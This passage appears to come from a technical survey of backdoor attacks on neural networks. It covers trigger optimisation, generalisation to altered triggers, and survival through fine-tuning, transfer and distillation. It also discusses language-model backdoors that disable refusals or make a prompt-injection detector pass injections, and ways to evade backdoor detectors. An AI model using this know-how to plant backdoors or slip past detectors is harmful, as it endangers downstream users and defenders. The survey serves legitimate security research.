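Multiple-gradient descent did better than fixed weights on all three tasks, which is hard to explain as a different compromise between them. When all the weights are positive, the exact minimum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, so no other solution can have a lower loss on every task. Accuracy is not the same as loss, but training with fixed weights probably did not reach the best solution for those weights. If so, some of the apparent trade-off in such comparisons comes from imperfect training.

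Other experiments in the paper suggest that the main task and the backdoor need not compete much. A classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet had a main-task accuracy of 65.3% with or without a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. The correct outputs for the two tasks differ only on inputs that contain the trigger, which are rare in ordinary use. This resembles a toy problem in which each loss has its own weight, so both can reach zero. A harder backdoor task was less successful. A network that counted faces learned to identify four particular people with 62% accuracy when the trigger was present, while its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

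### Optimising the trigger and the model together

Many attackers settle on a trigger before they train the model. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, instead adjusted both, a method they call input-model co-optimisation (IMC). In general form, their objective is

$$\min_{x,\theta}\ \ell(x;\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_f(x)+\nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

The term $\ell$ measures how far the attack is from producing the target output. The fidelity loss $\ell_f$ measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and the specificity loss $\ell_s$ measures how much the model's behaviour has changed on other inputs. The method alternates between updating the input and updating the model.

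Pang, Ji and colleagues first set fixed limits on the fidelity and specificity losses, then replaced them with weights, reasoning that the two approaches are equivalent. They are equivalent for well-behaved convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a limit could allow a compromise like R that no pair of weights would produce.

They report that the two kinds of change reinforce each other. In tests on images of skin lesions, they limited each kind to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the input gave the target class an average probability of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave about 0.4. Doing both gave more than 0.8. This exceeds the sum of the other two, although some gain was expected because the combined attack could make both changes up to the full limit.

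Those tests attacked one image at a time, but a backdoor normally needs one trigger that works on many images. The paper therefore also applied the method to TrojanNN, which optimises its trigger before training the model. The ASR rose by 39 percentage points in one traffic-sign test and by 36 in one CIFAR-10 test, with the trigger's size and transparency held fixed. The later *TrojanZoo* experiments showed a similar effect for BadNets, where joint optimisation with a very faint trigger raised the ASR by over 60% compared with a fixed trigger pattern.

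### Searching for many compromises at once

*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids weighting the goals by keeping a population of candidate triggers. It assumes the attacker can poison training data but knows nothing about the victim's model, so the attacker tests triggers on a stand-in model. Each candidate has three scores: the stand-in's training loss, the size of the change to the image, and how close that change is to the image's lowest frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual variations across the whole picture, which blurring and compression mostly preserve.

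An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the candidate triggers and favours those that no other candidate beats. One trigger beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Unlike a weighted sum, this search can keep a compromise like R.

The attacker still has to choose among the compromises. Liu and colleagues found that many of the surviving triggers were impractical, even though they were as good as the others in the Pareto sense, so they specified a preferred range of scores in advance. This replaces one set of numbers with another that is probably easier to choose.

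Their triggers achieved an ASR above 99% on five image datasets and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.23 percentage points. The reported ASR after image preprocessing was 90.23%, which is 50.09 points above the average of other attacks. That lead looks smaller in the detailed results of the extended version by Liu and colleagues. The 90.23% is an average over eight kinds or strengths of blurring, brightening and compression on CIFAR-10 alone, and the comparison group includes three variants of LADDER. By the figures in the paper, the other seven attacks averaged about 55%, and the best of them reached 73.60%.

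### Are the conflicts inherent?

Liu and colleagues say they demonstrate "inherent conflicts" among effectiveness, stealth and robustness to preprocessing. For effectiveness and stealth, they minimised a weighted sum of the training loss and the trigger's size for each of a range of weights. As the weight on the training loss rose, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew.

This pattern shows that some conflict exists, but it is weak evidence of how large the conflict is, because when an optimiser finds the exact minimum, putting more weight on one goal can never make that goal worse or the other one better. Nearly all the change also occurred within a narrow range of weights, where repeated runs gave very different results. A front with a bulge would cause such a jump, as with P and Q, but so would unreliable training. LADDER then found triggers that were both small and effective,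 which the weighted sum had mostly failed to do, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from using a weighted sum.

The goals must conflict when a trigger has size zero, because the image is unchanged and a model that gives one answer per image cannot give both the correct answer and the attacker's. Liu and colleagues used random low-frequency noise to test how faint a trigger can become before the attack suffers. At sizes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the attack success rate (ASR) was 86.12%, 95.89% and 99.04%. Moving the faintest noise to high frequencies raised its ASR to 100% but cut its ASR after preprocessing from 81.51% to 30.62%.

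Optimised triggers faced milder trade-offs. Liu and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with some of the goals left out:

| Goals in the search | ASR | Trigger size | ASR after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 99.88% | 2.9437 | 11.42% |
| Effectiveness and stealth | 99.99% | 0.4007 | 24.94% |
| Effectiveness and robustness | 99.85% | 3.5095 | 93.84% |
| Stealth and robustness | 94.83% | 0.2020 | 64.62% |
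| All three | 99.99% | 0.3183 | 82.52% |

Adding robustness as a goal alongside effectiveness and stealth did not measurably worsen either. The trigger also became smaller, which suggests that the search with two goals had not found the best solutions. Dropping stealth raised robustness by 11 points but made the trigger 11 times as large. That gain is uncertain because the paper reports the full method's robustness as 82.52% in this comparison and 90.23% elsewhere, a difference of nearly 8 points.

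*A Tale of Evil Twins* describes mutual reinforcement but also states that no attack can fully achieve efficacy, fidelity and specificity at the same time. These claims are compatible because mutual reinforcement means that giving up a little of one property can greatly improve another. The same is true in the toy problem, where moving $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 raises loss A by only 0.01 but lowers loss B by 0.19.

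They also prove a version of this claim for a simplified two-class classifier. They treat the region where the attacker must alter the model's decisions as a cap of a high-dimensional sphere. Moving the input towards the decision boundary makes the cap shallower, and in many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. For a shallow cap, the volume is proportional to the height raised to the power $(d+1)/2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $d=50$, their example value, reducing the height by 10% removes about 93% of the volume. Real decision boundaries are less regular, so the result explains why a small change to the input can greatly shrink the region the attacker must alter, but it doesn't predict by how much.

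Their detection tests show that a trade-off remains. When they let the attack change its inputs more and the model less on ImageNet, the detection rate rose from 17% to 53% for one detector of unusual inputs and fell from 63% to 44% for a detector of unusual models.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Effectiveness, stealth and robustness conflict at the extremes, but over much of the range an attacker can improve one with little loss in the others, and better optimisation widens the range where this is possible. The experiments in both papers used image classifiers, so they don't show how these goals interact in language models.

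### What the objectives leave out

Most of these objectives don't account for later training. In LADDER, "robustness" means surviving changes to the image, not to the model. When Liu and colleagues tested LADDER against five defences that alter the training process or the model, its ASR fell to between 0% and 25%, and most competing attacks did no better. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) describes a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It lists utility, effectiveness, efficiency and stealth as its goals, but not survival.

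The omission can seriously weaken an attack. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports that representative earlier attacks on language models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning.

Leaving a goal out of the loss does not always make an attack worse at it, though. The objective of IMC, the attack from *A Tale of Evil Twins*, has no term for later training. Yet when Pang and colleagues tested IMC for *TrojanZoo*, it kept an ASR of 88.7% after full tuning on CIFAR-10, while BadNets fell to 30.4%. An attack can therefore have a property its designers did not optimize for, so the terms in its objective are a poor guide to what a defender will face.

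The same experiments showed that the strength of IMC's trigger made it easier to detect with STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with a clean one and checks whether the trigger still dominates the prediction. STRIP caught 99% of IMC's triggered images but only 7% of those from BadNets. When Pang and colleagues adapted the attack to this detector, the detection rate fell by more than 85 percentage points in a test with a larger trigger.

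## Activation by altered or unseen triggers

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) above come from tests that used the exact training trigger. In practice, a camera may blur a sticker or a user may reword a sentence. A backdoor that fails after such changes is of little use to an attacker, but one that responds to anything similar to its trigger may activate by accident.

The sign reader with the yellow-sticker trigger illustrates three kinds of change. A yellow sticker photographed in heavy rain is the same trigger, distorted. A yellow parking notice that somebody happens to tape to the sign is a near miss, which the attacker would prefer the network to ignore. An orange star that the attacker chooses months later is a new trigger of a related kind. The network receives only pixels, so it can't distinguish accidents from attacks by who put the object there.

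### Distorted images

Many image attacks use a trigger with the same appearance and position in every image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that these attacks can fail when the trigger in a test image differs from the one used in training.

*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of triggers, such as their opacity or size, separately in training and testing. Across seven attacks, models trained on a weak trigger usually responded to stronger versions of it, but models trained on a strong trigger often ignored weaker versions. On CIFAR-10, every network trained at a single opacity failed at one or more test opacities. Even the best of them had an attack success rate of 10.61% at its worst test opacity, about chance with ten classes. Training on a mixture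 of opaque and faint triggers raised this worst-case rate to 92.77%.

A mismatch between the training and test triggers can also help the attacker avoid detection. When Lin, Zhao and colleagues tested a trigger somewhat fainter than the one used in training, the ASR fell from 99.65% to 91.62%, but the AUC of a detector called Scale-Up fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.62 (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation).

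Blur, compression and camera noise seem to matter less when the trigger is large. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) applied all three to photographs of people wearing trigger objects, then tested backdoored face-recognition networks on them. With sunglasses or a bandana as the trigger, ASR stayed high even where the distortion noticeably reduced the networks' accuracy. With some smaller objects, ASR and accuracy fell together. Large objects probably survive blurring better than the fine details that distinguish one face from another.

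### Physical objects

Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects, and trained three kinds of network on them. The table gives the ASR for each object when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, which is more than most attackers could control. Networks without a backdoor gave the attacker's label about 10% of the time.

| Trigger object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
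|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Earrings were the weakest trigger overall. Their 85% ASR on DenseNet may overstate their effect, because that network correctly recognised only 63% of people without the trigger and may often have given the attacker's label by mistake. Wenger and colleagues traced the earrings' weakness to their position. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR on VGG16 was 99%. But they trained new networks for each position, so the experiment shows where a network can learn a trigger, not whether an existing backdoor still works when the trigger moves.

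In another test, the researchers digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas into the training images. The resulting networks responded about as well to people wearing the real objects. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), in its review of physical attacks, describes a similar result for a lane-detection system, where real traffic cones activated a backdoor learned from edited images.

Object detectors, which locate things in a scene, face larger changes in distance and angle. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) found that earlier attacks on detectors improved performance only in digital tests and were not robust to physical conditions. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested triggers at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles from 15° to 165°. Fixed-pattern triggers became significantly less successful as either changed. A detector trained on varied images of a basketball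 as the trigger responded to a real basketball.

The most robust results come from *CIS-BA* (2025), whose trigger depends on how objects interact in the scene rather than on the appearance of a single pattern. The attack achieved ASRs near 100% against two detectors in four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances. In two harder videos, with more extreme angles and longer distances, the rate fell by 5%.

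Much of this robustness came from variety in the training data. The volunteers in the face-recognition study posed indoors and outdoors, and the networks also trained on rotated and shifted copies of the photographs. High ASRs on new photographs therefore show that a network can learn a trigger in many forms, but are weaker evidence that it will respond to forms unlike any in its training data.

### Missing and substituted words

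Image networks often respond to part of a trigger, but text triggers can lose most of their effect when words are removed. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word phrase changed a model's judgement of film reviews with an ASR of 99.23%, which fell to 20.94% when only one word remained. With longer triggers, the ASR rose as more words were kept.

Li, Han and colleagues found nearly the opposite in chat models with backdoors that switch off refusals. They replaced the trigger words with alternatives and still obtained harmful answers. They also found that adding a trigger moved the model's internal representation of a harmful request close to those of harmless requests. If the backdoor works through this shift, several different words might produce it. The film-review backdoor may have depended more on the exact phrase, but the two studies differ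 in too many ways to determine why their results differ.

### Lilith and the trigger generalisation gap

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, investigated whether a backdoor planted with one trigger would respond to triggers absent from training. As in LADDER, the attacker can only poison training data and designs the triggers on a stand-in model. They call the trigger in the training data the anchor and the later triggers its family. The trigger generalisation gap (TGG) is the amount of ASR lost by switching from the anchor to the family:

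$$\text{TGG}=\max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{anchor}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{family}}\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and 1% of the data poisoned, the anchor had an ASR of 99.5% and the family averaged 97.1%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. A small gap is impressive only if the ASR is also high, because a backdoor that worked 30% of the time with either kind of trigger would have a gap of zero.

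The paper explains small gaps with a geometric picture. A classifier turns each image into a representation, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and gives every class a score. Images with the anchor trigger form a cloud of points. At the centre of this cloud, the attacker's class leads the next-best class by a margin $\gamma$. Suppose that no score can change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance. At a distance $d$ from the centre, the attacker's class may have lost up to $Ld$ and a rival may have gained up to $Ld$, so the lead is at least

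$$\gamma-2Ld$$

The attacker's class therefore wins everywhere within a distance of $\gamma/2L$. Images with another trigger form their own cloud. Let $a$ be the distance between the two centres, and let $r$ be the radius around the second centre that contains a share $1-\delta$ of its points. The new trigger works on at least that share of images if

$$a+r<\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

For example, with $\gamma=6$ and $L=1$, the attacker's class has the highest score everywhere within 3 units of the anchor's centre. Suppose a new trigger's centre is 1.5 units away, and 95% of its images lie within 1 unit of that new centre. Those images are at most $1.5+1=2.5$ units from the anchor's centre, so the new trigger's ASR is at least 95%. If its centre were 4 units away, the guarantee would no longer apply, although the trigger might still work because scores often change more slowly than the limit allows.

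Feng and colleagues assume that scores change at a limited rate near the anchor, that the victim's network has learned a compact cloud with a positive margin, that small changes to the trigger cause only limited changes in the representation, and that the geometry of the stand-in is close enough to that of the victim's model. They acknowledge that poisoning does not always produce a compact cloud and that the match between models is not guaranteed. They also did not estimate an overall value for $L$. The inequality may explain the results, but the experiments did not directly check whether the victims' networks satisfied it.

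Feng and colleagues tested 75 combinations of five datasets, five network designs and three poisoning rates. The family's average ASR was at least 90.0% in every combination, and the largest gap was 5.4 points. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 5.3 points, which a careful user might notice.

They also compared different sources of new triggers on CIFAR-10:

| New triggers | ASR | Gap (points) |
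|---|---|---|
| Chosen to match the anchor's representation | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| Random, within the permitted range | 75.0% | 24.5 |
| Outside that range | 10.1% | 89.4 |

They conclude that a matching representation matters more than how the attacker generates the triggers. But evenly spaced triggers reached 91.4% success, and the paper mentions limiting their range but not checking their representations. Staying within that range may therefore explain a good part of the success.

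The new triggers were "unseen" only in the sense that they were absent from the victim's training data. The attacker designed them to be related to the anchor, so the results do not suggest that a backdoor planted with sunglasses would respond to a bandana.

### One phrase, two learned rules

A backdoor has a good chance of generalising if the attacker chooses related triggers in advance. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, instead planted an ordinary phrase and examined what the model had learned. The model was a small version of Qwen with an adapter that detects prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a language model disobey its instructions. The backdoor made it label an injection harmless if the text opened by citing a numbered section of a particular internet standard.

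Lelle tried 42 openings in 10 categories. The Qwen adapter had learned something narrower than the expected structural rule, which was roughly "any technical authority followed by a section number". Such a rule was expected because an adapter might encode it more compactly than an exact phrase. The table gives the results for this adapter and for two others trained on the same data for a small Llama model.

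| Opening of the text | Qwen | Llama, two adapters |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase from training | 100% | 90–97% |
| Changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 69–74% |
| Another standard in the same series, with a section | 92% | 21–26% |
| A standard in the same series, no section | 81% | 22–27% |
| Another technical authority, with a section | 20% | 43–48% |
| Another technical authority, no section | 16% | 54–59% |
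| A section number alone | 3% | 23–27% |
| A legal citation | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 19–22% |
| A claim of authority | 1% | 1–8% |

The Qwen adapter responded mainly to the name of the standards series. The section number made little difference, and other authorities cited in the same format rarely activated the backdoor. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

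The Llama adapters had learned to respond to the common word that opened the phrase. Openings that began with the same letters as that word had an average ASR of 84–90%, compared with 6–10% for the others. One random control phrase happened to begin with the same token and activated the backdoors 85% and 90% of the time. A third Llama adapter learned the backdoor poorly, with an ASR of about 30% on the original phrase. Lelle could not explain why the two model families responded to different words.

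The backdoor also generalised less well in adapters that had not fully learned it. In a Qwen adapter with an ASR of 53% on the original phrase, other citations from the series worked 26% of the time.

These results don't contradict *Lilith*. Two inputs that look alike to a person can be far apart in a model's representation, and a random phrase can be close to a trigger because both start with the same token. But Lelle did not measure margins or distances for the openings, so applying this geometric explanation to these adapters is an inference.

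### Training a model to reject near misses

An attacker might want a backdoor that responds only to one exact pattern rather than a large family of patterns. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a way to evade its detector. The detector examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adapted to a new task. It tries to reconstruct a faint trigger for every class and flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach.

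In the experiment, a model backdoored with a faint trigger was trained further to give the correct label whenever the trigger was slightly altered. The averages below cover ten datasets.

| | Standard backdoor | After training to reject altered triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, classes used in training | 99.0% | 64.1% |
| ASR, other classes | 96.7% | 48.0% |
| Clean accuracy, classes used in training | 81.7% | 81.6% |
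| ASR of the detector's reconstructed trigger | 95.3% | 69.8% |

The exact trigger became much less reliable, although training had rewarded the model for responding to it. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to differences between the images underneath the trigger. *Lilith*'s geometric picture gives a similar explanation. The same trigger on different images produces a cloud of representations, and a region smaller than this cloud will exclude some of them. But the paper does not report how often altered triggers still activated the backdoor, so the smaller region is inferred from the training goal and the lower ASRs.

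By the paper's count, the detector still flagged 8 of the 10 models. The paper excludes the model for UCF101, a dataset of human actions, because the reconstructed trigger worked on only 31% of images, below the required 50%. But it counts the model for DTD, a dataset of textures, whose reconstructed trigger worked on only 32%. Applying the same rule to both would leave 7 of 10.

One modified attack is too little evidence for Jindal and colleagues' claim that their results prove evading the detector would inevitably harm the attack. As with other combined losses, a poor balance between the goals could exaggerate the conflict. Their tests also included WaNet, which slightly bends the image and trains the model to ignore incorrectly bent versions. Its average ASR was 92.5% on the classes used in training and 81.6% on the others. A selective backdoor can evidently be more reliable than the one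 in the modified attack, although without a version of WaNet that omits this training, we can't tell how much selectivity reduced its ASR.

### The costs of a broad or narrow trigger

How often a broad backdoor goes off by accident depends on how common near misses are. If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs are near misses and a share $s$ of those activate the backdoor, they add about

$$q\times s$$

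to the false trigger rate (FTR). Suppose that one injection in 200 happened to open with the word that the Llama adapters had learned, and that 90% of these activated the backdoor. The FTR would rise by 0.45 percentage points, or 45 missed injections in every 10,000. Citations of internet standards are probably much rarer, so the Qwen adapter might almost never misfire, even though it accepts many different citations. Lelle measured how often such openings activate the backdoors but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

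Clean accuracy may not reveal the problem if the test set contains few near misses. The two Llama adapters still classified about 96% of ordinary test prompts correctly, compared with 98% for adapters without a backdoor.

Sunglasses are a reliable trigger, but they are common enough to cause frequent false triggers. Triggers made of ordinary text create a similar risk in agents. The faint artificial patterns in *Lilith* probably occur by chance much less often, so a backdoor might accept a large family of them with few accidental activations. This is also an inference, because the paper's metrics do not include the FTR.

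Lelle found direct evidence that a backdoor can be easier to detect when inputs other than its exact trigger also activate it. Lelle's detector tries a set of openings on an adapter and looks for unusually high activation. When the set included other citations from the trigger's series, but not the trigger itself, the detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters. When the set included no citations from that series, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. It flagged none of the four clean adapters, but Lelle had used those same adapters to set the thresholds.

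A backdoor that many different triggers can activate is not always easy to detect, though. Feng and colleagues tested three detectors against *Lilith*, and all three performed near chance, with low detection rates. A defender who tries random phrases or visible patches is unlikely to find a working trigger if the backdoor responds only to faint, specially designed patterns.

Lelle's second trigger allows the closest comparison between broad and narrow backdoors in a single model. It was a longer phrase made mostly of common words, and the Qwen adapters did not reduce it to one word. In one adapter, the ASR was 82% for the exact phrase, 78% with a different verb and 42% in capitals. Unrelated openings almost never activated the backdoor in any of the adapters. When Lelle removed all versions of the phrase from the detector's set, one of its two statistics could no longer distinguish poisoned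 adapters from clean ones, and the other clearly flagged two out of three. The narrower backdoor was harder to find but also less reliable, with an average ASR of 79% against 100% for the first phrase. The two phrases differed in length, vocabulary and meaning, so the narrowness may not have caused the lower ASR.

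## Transfer to other datasets, tasks and models

A backdoor can also fail when the trigger stays the same but the setting changes. The owner of the sign reader might retrain it on signs from another country, which changes the dataset. Someone might use its feature extractor to build a house-number reader, which changes the task but keeps the pre-trained model. A company might train a smaller network to imitate the sign reader's outputs, which produces a new model whose weights the attacker never altered.

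Testing a backdoor on a new dataset or task usually involves further training of the model, as in the *BadNets* test on Swedish signs, so it also tests stability. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending pre-trained language models, combines the two properties under the term "task-agnostic transferability", meaning that a backdoor survives fine-tuning and then works on any later task.

### A stable backdoor that did not transfer

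The *TrojanZoo* experiments, on image classifiers that are now several years old, nearly separate the two properties. Pang and colleagues retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and, in another test, moved backdoored networks from the ten-class ImageNet subset to CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR before and after each change.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before retraining | After full tuning on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset, before the move | After the move to CIFAR-10 |
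|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 27.1% | 95.2% | 26.9% |
| Reflection backdoor | 79.2% | 12.4% | 94.6% | 11.0% |
| Latent backdoor | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 10.0% |
| Input-model co-optimisation (IMC) | 100.0% | 88.7% | 98.4% | 14.3% |

The latent backdoor was the most stable of the five attacks but transferred worst, with its ASR after transfer at the chance level for ten classes. When it produced the attacker's label after transfer, the network's average confidence in that label was only 0.38, compared with 0.84 for BadNets, so these successes were probably accidental. BadNets lost more than half its ASR during retraining but transferred far better than any other attack.

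The retraining test used a faint trigger and the move used an opaque one, so BadNets' 30.4% and 77.0% are not directly comparable. A more visible trigger might have survived retraining better. The difference in triggers can't easily explain the latent backdoor's results, because that backdoor survived with the faint trigger and failed with the opaque one.

Pang and colleagues conclude that weaker attacks transfer better across datasets, reasoning that a very effective attack often has to overfit its trigger and model to the original data. The evidence for this comes mostly from one attack, BadNets, which had the lowest ASR on the ImageNet subset and the highest after transfer. The other four attacks don't fit the pattern. The reflection backdoor was the second weakest before transfer and kept only 11.0%, while IMC was the strongest and kept 14.3%.

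Another explanation is that BadNets uses an arbitrary pattern, whereas TrojanNN, the latent backdoor and IMC compute their patterns from a particular model. A pattern fitted to one network's features may have little effect once those features change. This is also a kind of overfitting, but it comes from how the attacker makes the trigger rather than from the strength of the attack.

Most attacks failed to transfer in the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to the ImageNet subset. Pang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on complex images extracts features that still work on simple ones and carry the trigger's signal, whereas features learned from simple images are less useful on a harder dataset.

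Changing only the classifier weakened the attacks much less. When Pang and colleagues kept the feature extractor and retrained the classifier on CIFAR-10, no attack lost more than 2.2 points. When they replaced the classifier with one of four other types, the latent backdoor lost at most 0.2 points and BadNets at most 7.7.

### What the latent backdoor assumes

The latent backdoor's failure is less surprising given its intended use. *Regula Sub-rosa* describes an attacker who targets a class that the released model doesn't yet recognise, such as a particular politician in a model that recognises film stars. The backdoor stays dormant until a user adds the politician as a class, and the user's own training completes it.

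The attack relies on triggered images having nearly the same representation as real images of the target. For this to happen, the user must add the target class and freeze the early layers that produce the representation, leaving them unchanged during training.

When both conditions held, the attack had an ASR of 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker needed at most 50 images of the target. With a single image, the average ASR ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model except on faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

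The iris test involved a new task, because the original model recognised faces. But the attacker first retrained the model on irises, using images of 480 other people and three of the target, so the backdoor transferred to a task that the attacker had already prepared for.

If the ten ImageNet classes in *TrojanZoo* did not match those of CIFAR-10, the transfer did not meet the condition about the target class. That alone could explain the latent backdoor's 10.0%, without any overfitting.

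Results seem to conflict on whether a backdoor survives when more layers are retrained. *Regula Sub-rosa* tested four defences and found that only training more layers worked, although this could lower clean accuracy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) tested the latent backdoor on an ImageNet model that was fully fine-tuned to classify satellite and aerial photographs. The ASR was 2.3%, about chance for 45 classes. In *TrojanZoo*, the same kind of attack kept an ASR of 95.3% after full fine-tuning. The most likely reason for the difference is that *TrojanZoo* retrained its networks on the dataset they had already learned, which would have changed the early layers little. Surviving retraining on the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor will survive a change of task.

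### How similar the new data must be

Jin and colleagues designed their attack to survive full fine-tuning on different data. The attacker trains the model on both the backdoor and an ordinary task like the victim's, then suppresses the backdoor until the victim's fine-tuning on clean data brings it back. The attacker has to guess the type of task and the target class, and needs some data similar to the victim's.

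The evaluation also used a stricter measure than ordinary ASR. It excludes images that already belong to the target class and counts a success only if the trigger changes the model's answer to the target. The distinction matters most when there are few classes. When the task was to classify tissue images as "tumour" or "no tumour", the latent backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 57.0% but changed the answer on only 1.9% of eligible images.

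By the stricter measure, the new attack transferred well between two collections of aerial photographs that both included the target class, parking lots. It succeeded on 87.5% of eligible images with a ResNet-50 model and 48.9% with a CLIP model. The test on tissue images involved a smaller change, from three hospitals to a fourth, and the attack succeeded on 71.8% with ResNet-50.

An attack can fail to transfer even between datasets with the same labels. One attack prepared with photographs of house numbers succeeded on 45.2% of images when the victim also fine-tuned on house numbers, but on only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, and the model classified the handwritten ones with 99.4% accuracy.

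### Tying the trigger to a representation

An attacker who can't guess the target class can do without one. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, studied BERT and similar language models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a user's classifier then reads. Their attack makes every triggered text produce the same list, $v$, which the attacker chooses in advance. In general form, the objective is

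$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|g_\theta(\tau(x))-v\|^2+\|g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\|^2\,\big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the backdoored model's representation and $g_0$ is the original model's. The first term moves triggered texts to $v$, and the second keeps ordinary texts where they were. If a user adds a classifier $h$, and fine-tuning does not disturb $g_\theta$ too much, then

$$h(g_\theta(\tau(x)))\approx h(v)$$

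for every text $x$. All triggered texts therefore receive the same label, whatever the task.

The attacker doesn't know which label that will be, because it depends on the user's classifier. To compensate, Shen, Ji and colleagues planted several triggers with different values of $v$. In their better arrangement, eight triggers covered averages of 95% and 90% of the labels in two four-class tasks, but only 68% in a nine-class task.

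They measured the average number of trigger copies needed to change the model's answer, so lower numbers mean a stronger backdoor. The next table compares their attack with RIPPLES, an earlier attack that ties its trigger to a label in a particular task, here judging whether short film reviews are positive.

| Later task | RIPPLES | Representation-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 1.00 | 1.00 |
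| Amazon reviews | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Long film reviews | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Abusive tweets | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Spam in a collection of company emails | 9.30 | 5.02 |

Longer texts generally need more copies, which explains part of the rise. But tweets are short, so RIPPLES' difficulty with them probably comes from the change of task. Neither attack did well on the emails.

These numbers do not correspond directly to ASR. In a separate comparison, six triggers needed an average of 2.12 copies, and a single copy at the start of the text gave an average ASR of 78.3%.

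The triggers' strength after fine-tuning depended on how much data the user trained on. Shen, Ji and colleagues used between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. With small datasets, most of the nine triggers kept their strength. The triggers generally weakened from 128,000 reviews onwards, some of them severely, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Over 25 passes through the same data, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off, which suggests that new examples weaken this backdoor more than extra training on old ones.

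They argue that the threat remains realistic because most classification datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, have fewer than 100,000 examples. This argument is reasonable for the tasks they examined, but 128,000 examples is not a general safety threshold, since the figure comes from one model and one type of review.

The same approach can work on sound. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker can create without knowing what task the model will later be used for. Its trigger lowered performance on every task in a speech benchmark, in some cases to about the level of random guessing. However, making a model fail is easier than making it give a chosen answer.

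### Passing a backdoor to a student

Distillation is a harder test, because the student starts with its own weights. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model backdoors pass from teacher to student when the user chooses clean prompts. The student learned to match the teacher's logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Logits give the student more information than the teacher's finished text would.

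The experiments began with six existing backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The teacher and student were both versions of Llama 2, and the distillation data was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Backdoor | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (one rare word) | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA (any of several triggers) | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
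| CTBA (several triggers together) | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper (a phrase about the date) | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI (a topic) | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p (planted through poisoned human feedback) | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student had an ASR above 5.7%. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students' low rates are less informative. The last row is better evidence because the teacher's ASR was 93.3% and the student's was 2.0%.

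De Muri and colleagues then designed T-MTB, a backdoor for distillation. They summarise its success as student ASRs of up to about 60%, although some experiments gave higher figures and many gave far lower ones. They deliberately used the most successful way of choosing triggers for each dataset, which favours the attacker.

### Rare triggers and common ones

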